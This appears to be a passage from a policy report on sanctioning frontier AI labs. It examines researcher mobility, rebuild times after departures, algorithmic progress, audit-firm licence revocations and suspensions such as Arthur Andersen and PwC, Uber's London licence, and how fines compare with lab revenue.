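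If AI research depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a rival gains more by hiring a lab's researchers than by stealing its documents, and most by hiring people who already work together. The lab also loses more, because its remaining staff may not fully understand the code and notes left behind. A sanction that scatters a team across ten employers could therefore slow the work even if every member stays in the industry. But AI researchers probably relearn lost skills faster than weapons designers, because they can run many experiments in a week and see at once what went wrong.

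### How often AI staff move, and what firms gain

Two large studies have tried to measure this from online career histories. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to map moves from AI jobs at one firm to jobs at another between 2010 and 2022. They identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, and treated the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia as separate markets.

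AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the share of AI staff hired by the top tenth of firms rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. But the leading firms changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, which scores a firm higher if well-connected firms lose staff to it, and defined the top tenth as the core. In the United States, 72.6% of core firms in the AI network were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs.

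When a firm's centrality in the AI network rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (shares plus debt) was also about 2.3% higher the next year, after allowing for workforce size. This suggests that losing its place in the hiring market could cost a sanctioned lab's owners money on top of the fine. However, investors and job-seekers may simply favour the same promising firms. The data also stop in 2022 and cover companies such as Walmart and General Motors, so they describe the wider market for AI skills better than they describe frontier labs.

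Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, asked whether the hiring firm becomes more productive. They matched about 460 million job records from Revelio Labs, a career-data company, to the accounts of 3,502 listed American firms from 2010 to 2023. For each firm, they calculated how heavily the previous employers of its AI recruits relied on AI staff. They then estimated whether firms that hired from AI-heavy employers sold more with the same materials, capital and labour.

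They did, but only slightly. Wang and colleagues estimate the contribution to productivity at about 0.5%, compared with 2% to 3% for ordinary IT staff in earlier studies. But AI staff made up only 0.2% of the workforce, while IT staff made up about 2%. Relative to their share of the workforce, AI staff had two to three times the effect of IT staff.

The gain came mainly from hiring from "flat" firms, which have few layers of management, or "lean" ones, which run many quick experiments. Recruits from other firms brought little or no measurable benefit. This fits the idea that people learn transferable skills by doing varied work, and frontier labs experiment constantly. The measure of flatness is weak, though. It divides headcount by the number of management levels, which can't exceed twelve, so very large firms tend to look flat. Better-run firms may also choose better recruits, but the results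 pointed the same way when Wang and colleagues corrected for this using state differences in non-compete enforcement.

Neither study shows how many people leave a frontier lab in a normal year. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At a constant annual rate, that is a loss of about 11% a year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers in the technology industry at about 9%.

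According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten firms up to August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Fast growth inflates these ratios, because a lab that doubles in size must hire many people even if few leave. If each lab grew in 2025 at the average rate Zeki gives for it since 2022, the number of people who left that year was equal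 to about 7% of Anthropic's research staff at the start of the year and about 21% of OpenAI's.

Zeki also found that, of those who left DeepMind in the past twelve months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, so 60% went to three direct competitors. If half of a sanctioned lab's researchers left and went to competitors in the same proportions, those three would employ 30% of its original team. That is well below the 60% at which the regulator in the earlier example no longer had a reason to act. But the 30% figure would understate the problem if the people rivals most want are also the ones whose work is most dangerous.

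### Google DeepMind after its departures

Google DeepMind lost several senior researchers in the summer of 2026. On 18 June Noam Shazeer, one of three leaders of its Gemini models, announced that he was moving to OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed. By August, according to Nolan, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind.

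Google had already paid once to get Shazeer back, after he left to co-found the chatbot company Character.ai. He returned in 2024 as part of a deal in which Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). Google's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after the two June announcements. Kahn links the fall to the announcements, although markets worldwide also fell that week.

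On 5 August, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals were the remaining leaders of Gemini, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup*. On the same day, Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

Eight weeks later Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon. It scored 53 on an index that combines several tests of ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that size, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its successor took first place on 28 October with 59, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). All three leaders of Gemini had left, and within three months Google had the highest-ranked model.

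This is good evidence that a large lab can lose famous people and keep releasing strong models for a while. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because the departing leaders had probably made many of the decisions behind Gemini 4 before they left, so the effect of losing them may only appear in models released in 2027. DeepMind was also still hiring two researchers for each one who left and kept all of Google's compute, while a lab under sanction might have trouble both hiring researchers and keeping its compute.

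The founders of Discovery Loop took their knowledge with them but still needed computing capacity. Herzlich (2026) reported in the New York Post that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had agreed to supply it and to invest in the start-up. Few sanctioned labs would give the same support to staff who had just left.

### How long leavers need to rebuild

Five recent efforts give some idea of how long experienced researchers take to produce a competitive model when starting afresh. "Competitive" here means general-purpose and close to the best available at release.

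| Lab | Start | Money and compute | First competitive model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021, by former OpenAI staff | About $700 million raised by April 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | About 2 years |
| xAI | March 2023 | $6 billion raised in May 2024; about 20,000 H100 chips for this model, by Elon Musk's account | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Part of a company with about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months |
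| Thinking Machines | February 2025, by former OpenAI staff | $2 billion raised in July 2025 | None among the leaders by December 2026 | Over 21 months so far |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist | $3 billion raised by April 2025; access to Google's chips | None among the leaders by December 2026 | Over 29 months so far |

The dates involve some judgement. Anthropic released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, which was stronger. Anthropic didn't match OpenAI's best model until March 2024, so by that measure it took three years to catch up.

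Meta is the closest parallel to a rival that hires a sanctioned lab's staff. It already had chips, data and engineers when it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite reports of pay packages worth $200 million to $500 million. Nine months later, Meta had a competitive model. It said the new team's methods could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, which suggests that the recruits brought valuable knowledge. In October 2026, a later Meta model, Muse Wonder, scored above Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's test of office work, although Carbon led the overall index.

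The recruits do not account for the whole difference between nine months at Meta and two years at Anthropic. Meta could also spend more in a week than Anthropic raised in its first year. Investors give the most money to the most admired researchers, so talent and money tend to come together, and five cases are far too few to separate their effects. Reaching the frontier has also become more expensive. In 2021 a few hundred million dollars paid for a serious attempt, but Thinking Machines later raised $2 billion in a single round and has not reached the frontier.

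The two labs without a leading model have different aims from the rest. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so its lack of a product is partly a choice. Thinking Machines began with a service for adapting other developers' models. A start-up that attracts researchers from a sanctioned lab can lose them just as easily. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced a departure on 27 July, citing exhaustion, and two days later news emerged that Weng would lead research at OpenAI on AI that improves itself.

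By a rough estimate, staff who join an established rival could have a comparable project running in three to nine months, because the rival already has chips and working code. Those who start their own company would need about a year and a half to two years if they raised billions of dollars, and might never catch up. The three-to-nine-month range is a guess, because nobody has published a measurement of how quickly a transferred team becomes productive.

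The delay matters when a regulator stops work for a limited time. If half of the forbidden work restarts at a rival after six months, the relocated share averages 25% in the first year and 50% in the second. A 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act might end before anyone had rebuilt anything. But a short order also lets the original lab resume sooner, so it gives time to repair the model without ending the work.

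### Better algorithms make knowledge more valuable

Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting ability out of the same compute, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was published on 4 December 2026. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. An outside analysis, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives a similar guess, that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

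If so, a lab's success depends more on what its researchers know than the cost of its data centres suggests. A new company using similar methods might also train a comparable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in most frontier AI laws and bills, and so not be covered by them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. It places many AI tests on a single scale and compares models' scores with the compute used to train them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to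 train today could be matched next year with 10²⁵ operations at the first rate, and with as few as 10²⁴ at the top of the second range.

MIRI's figure seems more relevant to staff who leave, since they want to reproduce something that already exists. But part of the saving may come from published research, better data or training on a stronger model's answers, none of which requires anyone to leave the lab.

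Rapid progress also makes knowledge go out of date. If compute efficiency improves sixfold each year, a researcher who spends six months away from the work returns with methods that need about 2.4 times as much compute as the current best, and after a year they need six times as much. The researcher's general judgement probably stays useful for longer, so keeping someone out of work for a few months is better at protecting a lab's latest methods than at preventing a rival from benefiting from that person's new ideas.

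Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Staff who leave can take an algorithm with them, but they need someone else's chips to improve it.

### Automated research keeps more of it inside the lab

AI systems are taking over work that used to depend on staff. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.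 Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models.

When AI agents run the experiments, the results accumulate in the lab's logs and code, so fewer exist only in someone's memory. Departing staff also lose access to the lab's best models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest one on sale. Anyone who resigned in December lost access to the November model, and no new employer could rent it.

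Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two labs' figures are compatible, since a model can write nearly all the code while people decide what it should do. But in late November, Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

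*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that speeding up engineering 1.6 times makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because labs also need research ideas and compute for experiments. AI coding may even help staff who leave, since they can use commercial models to replace much of the software they had to leave behind.

Research judgement, the asset most certain to leave with a researcher, is also becoming less exclusive. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them so that programming skill didn't affect the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since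 December 2025. A rival that can buy this judgement by the hour has less reason to pay a very large sum for an ordinary researcher.

Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task. A description wasn't enough for them, just as it wasn't enough for Collins's laser builders. For now, a rival that wants this kind of knowledge has to hire the people who have it.

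## Revoking a firm's licence to operate

Frontier labs don't yet need a licence to operate, so the closest precedent for revoking one comes from audit firms, which check other companies' accounts. Most of an audit firm's value lies in staff who know its clients' businesses, and the firm can't work without official permission. When a regulator withdraws that permission, all the staff enter the job market at once, as a lab's researchers would.

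### How Arthur Andersen came apart

Until 2002, Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It had 26,000 employees in the United States, annual US revenue of $4 billion and about 2,300 public companies as clients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture* (2002). One client was the energy trader Enron, which admitted in October 2001 that its accounts were wrong. In January 2002, Andersen disclosed that its staff had shredded Enron documents.

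Prosecutors offered Andersen a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a criminal charge and drops it if the company keeps to agreed terms, without requiring Andersen to plead guilty. Andersen refused and demanded that the Justice Department clear it of any wrongdoing, according to the law professor Samuel Buell in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. The department then indicted the firm for obstruction of justice and repeated the offer, which Andersen again refused.

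The indictment became public on 14 March 2002. Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit pleaded guilty in April, and a jury convicted the firm after a six-week trial (Brickey, 2003). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't let convicted felons audit public companies, and on the day of the verdict, 15 June, Andersen told it that it would stop doing so by 31 August. The trial court itself imposed only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation (Ainslie, *Indicting corporations revisited*). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2005, when Andersen no longer had an audit practice to reopen. The justices found that the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone at Andersen knew they were doing wrong.

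Most of the Andersen clients studied in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) left before the firm was convicted, while it still had permission to audit them. The study covered 407 clients that moved to one of the four remaining big firms. Only five had switched before the indictment, but 287 had done so by the day of the verdict.

Staff left at almost the same time, often in whole teams. By the time of the verdict, Andersen was down to about 10,000 US employees. About half of the original 26,000 moved in deals with other firms, including some 750 partners and 7,000 staff who joined the other big four. Ernst & Young agreed to take about 200 partners and at least 1,000 staff, and signed up 54 of Andersen's 83 overseas partnerships.

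A few people could take a whole line of business to a rival. The Los Angeles Times reported that Deloitte hired two of the top partners in Andersen's casino practice, won clients including MGM Mirage and Harrah's, and came to audit 70% of America's listed casino companies. Blouin and colleagues describe how Casella, a waste company, appointed KPMG in May 2002 because it expected its Andersen team to go there. The team's office joined PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) instead, and Casella dropped KPMG to follow it there less than four weeks after the appointment.

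The collapse barely hurt some employees. One litigation specialist found essentially the same job elsewhere for 40% more pay, and a Houston recruiter said that even people who had worked on the Enron account were finding jobs easily. Others felt like second-class citizens at their new firms. Ainslie counts about 28,000 lost jobs in the United States, but this overstates the lasting harm because so many people moved straight into similar work. The partners also lost money they had invested in the firm, as the founder in the earlier example would lose the value of a stake in the lab.

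Andersen was left with a small staff handling lawsuits. Enron's investors and creditors wanted to know whether they could also sue the firms that had taken over its people. An Ernst & Young manager thought not: "We hired people, and you can't stop somebody from hiring people." PwC preferred to win clients through ordinary bidding, partly because it feared litigation over whether it was Andersen's successor and partly because large teams are hard to absorb. It took on about 660 former Andersen employees, while each of the other three big firms took more than 2,000. Legal uncertainty may therefore have discouraged PwC from hiring in bulk, although nobody had forbidden it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind a lab's successors, so a regulator could expect the same argument over whether a rival that hires most of a lab's team is a successor.

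### Did bad practice move with the staff?

If Andersen's auditors had learned to go easy on clients, dispersing them might have spread the habit to four other firms. Blouin and colleagues counted a client as following its old audit team if its new auditor had taken over the Andersen office that used to sign its accounts. By this measure, 226 of 407 clients (56%) followed their team.

Clients with aggressive accounts were more likely to follow their auditors. The study measured aggressiveness by discretionary accruals, which are adjustments to profit that depend on managers' judgement rather than cash received. A client whose discretionary accruals were one standard deviation higher had 55% higher odds of following. Clients with a large outside shareholder, who would presumably want a new auditor, were less likely to follow. This suggests that lenient auditing survived the closure, because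 the clients with most to gain from it were more likely to keep the same auditors.

In the next year's accounts, however, aggressive clients that had followed their Andersen team became less aggressive, while those that had switched to entirely new auditors kept reporting high accruals on average. One explanation is that the new firms watched their recruits closely. Established partners often double-checked the work of former Andersen partners, even on clients they had brought with them. The teams may also have learned from what happened to Andersen.

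However, the study covers only one year after the switch. It also leaves out Andersen's offices in New York, Chicago and Houston, because their staff often went to several different firms and Blouin and colleagues couldn't tell who had followed whom. The Houston office audited Enron, so the results apply better to ordinary Andersen auditors than to the people closest to the scandal.

A later study followed individuals for much longer. Feng Guo, Tim Seidel and colleagues compared recent audits by 199 former Andersen employees who had become partners at the Big Four with audits by 1,446 of their peers. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *BYU Study* (2022), 0.8% of the former Andersen employees' clients later had to correct their accounts, compared with 2.3% of the peers' clients. These former employees' clients were also less likely to report suspiciously small profits (12% against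 14.8%), and they paid 4.4% higher fees, which suggests that the auditors spent more time checking. Seidel thinks former Andersen staff want to repair their reputations and know from experience how badly careless auditing can end.

The former Andersen auditors may simply have been better to begin with. A reader commented under Going Concern's *Study* that the weaker Andersen people probably never got another job at a big firm. Everyone in the comparison had made partner, but the Andersen group had also got through a second round of hiring in 2002. Anyone who became a partner in the 2010s was probably fairly junior when Andersen collapsed, so we can learn little from the study about the managers who ran the firm.

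Together, the two studies suggest that dispersing a firm's staff mostly ended the bad practice, or at least didn't spread it. That is reassuring if a regulator's complaint is that a lab skips its tests, because rivals with stricter procedures could make the recruits follow them. It is less reassuring if the complaint is about the research itself. The firms that hired Andersen's staff wanted its clients and had no use for its mistakes, whereas a rival lab might hire researchers because they know how to build the model that worried the regulator.

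### Two suspensions with different endings

Regulators can also suspend a firm for a fixed time, which gives staff a job to wait for. Both big cases involve PwC, a network of legally separate national firms.

ChuoAoyama was PwC's firm in Japan. Its auditors had knowingly approved false accounts at Kanebo, a cosmetics company that had overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years. On 10 May 2006 the Financial Services Agency suspended most of ChuoAoyama's legally required audits for July and August. The agency also struck two accountants off the register and suspended a third for a year, according to its *Disciplinary Actions against an Audit Firm and Certified Public Accountants* (2006).

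PwC responded by splitting its Japanese business. It set up a smaller firm, Aarata, which the suspension didn't cover, and renamed the rest Misuzu. Many accountants moved to Aarata, according to Accounting Today's *Japan's Misuzu Audit Disbands*. Toyota and Sony moved too. Observers first expected Aarata to be a sister company, but by July analysts thought it would be a rival, according to The Japan Times' *ChuoAoyama starts its partial penalty period* (2006). The FRONTIER Act's orders would stop a lab from avoiding them this way, since they also bind its affiliates.

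Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that ChuoAoyama audited 469 listed companies in the year before the suspension. A year later, Misuzu and what remained of ChuoAoyama had 310 and Aarata had 52, so 107 clients, nearly a quarter, had left PwC's firms. Larger and faster-growing companies were the most likely to leave.

The clients that left after the suspension did not take their audit partners with them. In Japan, audit partners sign reports in their own names, and Skinner and Srinivasan found that none of the partners who had signed for these clients before the switch signed for them afterwards. They also found no evidence that partners were leaving ChuoAoyama. The regulator had timed the suspension to begin after the annual reporting season, clients were free to return, and the accountants' professional body discouraged rivals from poaching.

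Misuzu resumed work in September 2006, and no more clients left until another scandal broke in mid-December. Nikko Cordial, a brokerage that Misuzu audited, had inflated its profits. The accounts were for the year to March 2005, before the suspension, so they don't show that Misuzu returned to its old practices afterwards. But the scandal still led to the firm's closure, which PwC announced in February 2007. This time many clients followed their audit partners to new firms. The remaining 2,400 staff were to join the Japanese affiliates of Ernst & Young, Deloitte and KPMG, according to Accountancy Age's *Misuzu operations formally halt in Japan*.

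PwC Zhong Tian, the network's firm in mainland China, had a much worse suspension. In March 2024, the authorities accused the property developer Evergrande, whose accounts PwC had approved for years, of vastly inflating its revenue. Clients began to leave before regulators had decided what to do. *A Watershed Moment for PricewaterhouseCoopers* (Lan, 2024) reported that by 3 June, Zhong Tian had lost the 19 biggest of its 107 clients listed on mainland exchanges, worth more than a quarter of PwC's revenue in China. By July, some PwC accountants were looking for jobs at rivals, according to *PwC Is Grappling With an Exodus of Clients and Staff in China* (Bloomberg Law, 2024).

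On 13 September 2024, regulators took 441 million yuan (about $62 million) from PwC Zhongtian in fines and confiscated income, suspended the firm for six months and closed its Guangzhou branch. They also penalized 11 accountants and revoked the licences of four, according to Wang and Cheng (2024), in *PricewaterhouseCoopers Zhongtian Faces Heavy Fines and Multiple Impacts*. A Chinese competitor hired a 200-person team that had dominated the auditing of investment funds. PwC temporarily used its Singapore firm to keep its multinational clients during the suspension.

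| | ChuoAoyama | PwC Zhong Tian |
|---|---|---|
| Length of suspension | 2 months | 6 months |
| Clients before the order | Stable | Leaving for about six months |
| Listed clients | 469 before; 362 a year later, including 52 at Aarata | 107 before; fewer than 30 by April 2026 |
| Staff | No sign of partners leaving until the firm's closure; many accountants moved to Aarata | 291 partners at the end of 2023; 220 in June 2025 |
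| After the suspension | Stable until a second scandal, then closure | Clients and partners kept leaving |

Zhong Tian's losses continued after it went back to work. About 77 mainland partners left their roles between December 2024 and early June 2025, a few of them for other firms, according to Accounting Today's *PwC troubles in China deepen*. There were 291 partners at the start, according to The Edge Singapore. PwC's workforce in China shrank from more than 20,000 to about 13,000, according to Caixin's *PwC’s Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026). Not all of them went to competitors, since PwC was also cutting jobs.

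The length of the suspension explains only part of the difference. Chinese rules also bar state-owned companies from hiring an auditor that has been fined in the past three accounting years, according to The Irish Times' *PwC delays payouts for departing partners in Hong Kong and China* (2025). Caixin expects this to prevent state companies from hiring Zhong Tian until about March 2028. Staff who waited out the six months therefore returned to a firm that couldn't win back many of its best clients, while ChuoAoyama's auditors had work to return to.

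The owners, at least, couldn't escape all their losses by leaving. PwC delayed repaying the capital of partners who had recently retired in Hong Kong and mainland China, including some who had never worked on Evergrande. In 2026 its Hong Kong partners were set to miss further payouts because the firm kept the proceeds of an earlier business sale, according to *PwC Hong Kong partners to miss payouts after Evergrande-linked sanction* (Umesh, 2026). *China Evergrande's liquidation prompts some PwC partners to shield assets, contemplate divorce* (Accounting Today, 2026) describes steps some partners took to protect their personal assets.

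Hong Kong's audit regulator imposed a narrower restriction in its part of the case. In April 2026 it fined PwC HK$300 million and barred it for six months from auditing new clients that are listed companies or similar public-interest bodies, but let it keep existing ones (AFRC, 2026). This limits the firm's growth without forcing any client to find another auditor. A comparable order could stop a lab from taking on new customers or releasing new models while it fixed its safety testing. Researchers would still have jobs, but those who wanted to see their work released might leave rather than wait.

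### Uber's licence in London

Uber's situation in London was less like a lab's, because the company's value lay more in its app and customers than in its drivers, who could easily work for competitors. But it is a rare case of a regulator refusing a large technology company permission to operate and the company changing as a result.

Transport for London, which licenses the city's minicab operators, refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes, and software that could hide Uber's service from officials. Uber appealed, and the law let it keep operating in the meantime. By the time a court heard the case in June 2018, Uber had conceded that the refusal was justified, appointed independent directors to its British board and agreed to report possible crimes directly to the police. The court gave it a licence for only 15 months and required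 regular independent reports.

In November 2019, Transport for London again refused Uber a licence. A flaw in Uber's system had let unauthorised drivers put their photos on other people's accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber, which kept operating throughout, appealed again, tightened its identity checks and won an 18-month licence in September 2020.

Uber's drivers had no reason to move, since they could keep working throughout both appeals. The company still had a strong reason to improve, because it couldn't be sure a court would rule in its favour and would soon need another licence anyway. But letting a company operate during an appeal also lets the danger continue. Transport for London could tolerate this for nine months because the risk arose separately on each trip, which might not be true of a frontier model. A licensing system for labs would therefore need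 a separate power to suspend a single model during an appeal.

### Did prosecutors become too cautious?

After Andersen, the fear of destroying another firm became a standard reason not to convict one. The Justice Department usually settles with major companies through deferred or non-prosecution agreements, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* describes. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million under such an agreement. An indictment might have destroyed KPMG and left only three big audit firms.

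Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used a database of corporate convictions to test the fear that a conviction destroys a company. No publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Many convictions also came with compliance programmes, which defenders of deferred prosecution had called its main advantage. Markoff concludes that prosecutors should convict more companies and keep deferred prosecution agreements for extraordinary cases.

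One difficulty with Markoff's result is that prosecutors choose whom to convict. If they settled with the companies most likely to collapse, the ones they convicted would tend to be those more likely to survive. The result also covers only publicly traded companies, so Andersen, a partnership, isn't a counterexample. It doesn't cover the other firms most at risk of a run either, such as law partnerships.

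A conviction also does different damage in different industries. A convicted manufacturer can usually keep making its products, but Andersen's conviction automatically took away its permission to audit public companies. Markoff's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a criminal record alone would put a lab out of business. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of revoking a licence, because revocation itself takes away the lab's permission to operate.

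Others think that Andersen was responsible for its own collapse. Buell, who worked on the Enron prosecutions, argues that the case isn't evidence against indicting firms, since Andersen had two chances to avoid a trial. According to Skinner and Srinivasan, Andersen had also approved false accounts in the 1990s at Waste Management, another large client, and the resulting settlement with the SEC included a $7 million fine and a permanent injunction against further violations. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* goes further and concludes that the firm's "death penalty" was justified.

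These arguments are about whether Andersen deserved to close. A regulator also has to consider how closure affects everyone else, and here the caution has a better basis, because each firm that disappears makes the next one harder to punish. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that Andersen's collapse had significantly increased concentration among the largest firms. It also found that the four survivors audited over 78% of American public companies, which accounted for 99% of public companies' sales.

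### What closing a lab would involve

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each trained a competitive general-purpose model. If a regulator closed one of these labs, its researchers would have four established rivals they could move to, much as Andersen's auditors did.

These rivals would have little trouble absorbing the staff. If the closed lab employed 2,500 of the 20,900 people that Zeki Data tracked at ten firms, the other nine could hire half of the lab's staff by growing about 7%, or all of them by growing about 14%. Labs have been growing fast enough to do this. Computing capacity could be a tighter limit, since the recruits would have to share chips with the rivals' existing researchers.

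The fate of the closed lab's other assets therefore matters. Andersen left behind mainly lawsuits, but a lab would leave model weights, computing contracts and perhaps its own data centres. A competitor that hired the team and also bought these assets might resume the work within weeks instead of the three to nine months estimated earlier. A regulator revoking a licence would need to control the sale of these assets, or a competitor could end up taking over the lab cheaply.

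Whether society wants the work to continue also matters. Public companies still needed auditors after Andersen closed, so regulators had no objection to the work moving elsewhere if someone did it properly. Most of a lab's business is similar, because its customers would still want models that write software and answer questions. Many could switch suppliers more easily than a company can change auditors. But the Andersen precedent is discouraging for a regulator that wants to stop a dangerous line of research, because even a small specialist team could rebuild a practice.

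Closing one of five labs would also weaken competition. Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Five labs with 20% each would score 2,000, and if one closed and the others shared its customers equally, the score would rise to 2,500. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The real shares aren't equal, so closing the largest lab could do more damage and closing a small one less.

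Revoking a lab's licence might raise prices for customers, and it would leave government departments with fewer suppliers to turn to if another model proved unsafe. New firms might not take the lab's place. When Andersen closed, only 13% of its former clients went to an auditor outside the big four, according to the GAO, and no new firm grew to replace it.

By the earlier inequality, if half the dangerous work resumed elsewhere, revocation would be a credible threat only if its collateral damage was less than half the harm at stake. That is plausible for a lab that has repeatedly ignored orders or come close to causing a catastrophe, but hard to believe for one that has skipped a single test. A renewable licence would give the regulator more usable threats, such as a shorter renewal, a ban on new customers or a suspension with a fixed end date. ChuoAoyama's staff mostly waited for their firm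 to reopen, and a lab's researchers would have reason to do the same if they expected to get their compute, customers and projects back on a known date.

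## Fines and pay at risk

A fine takes money from a lab but leaves its researchers, chips and projects in place. Customers keep their supplier and rivals don't gain a trained team, so a regulator has less reason to hesitate over a fine than over revoking a licence. But a fine also does almost nothing to stop dangerous work directly, so it has to work by deterrence. That means it must be large enough to deter and must affect the people who make the decisions.

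### How the fines compare with revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That is about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. The table compares this with the maximum penalties for a single violation under the laws and bills described earlier.

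| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of OpenAI's annual revenue | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| FRONTIER Act, a reporting breach that lasts a year | $365 million | 0.7% | Under 3 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying a provisional order and the first final order | $1.35 billion | 2.7% | 10 days |
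| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying emergency orders for a year | $3.65 billion | 7.3% | 27 days |

The EU figure probably overstates the maximum fine as a share of a fast-growing lab's current revenue, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. If a lab's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is 1% of what it now earns.

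A fine takes a larger share of a lab's profit than of its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Four such quarters would bring in $67 billion and leave an adjusted operating profit of about $7.4 billion. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $2 billion, more than a quarter of that profit.

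But Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it could pay that fine 65 times over. It raised $65 billion of the total in a single round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports. A start-up without such backing might have to cut staff or computing to pay even a small fine.

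### Who bears the cost

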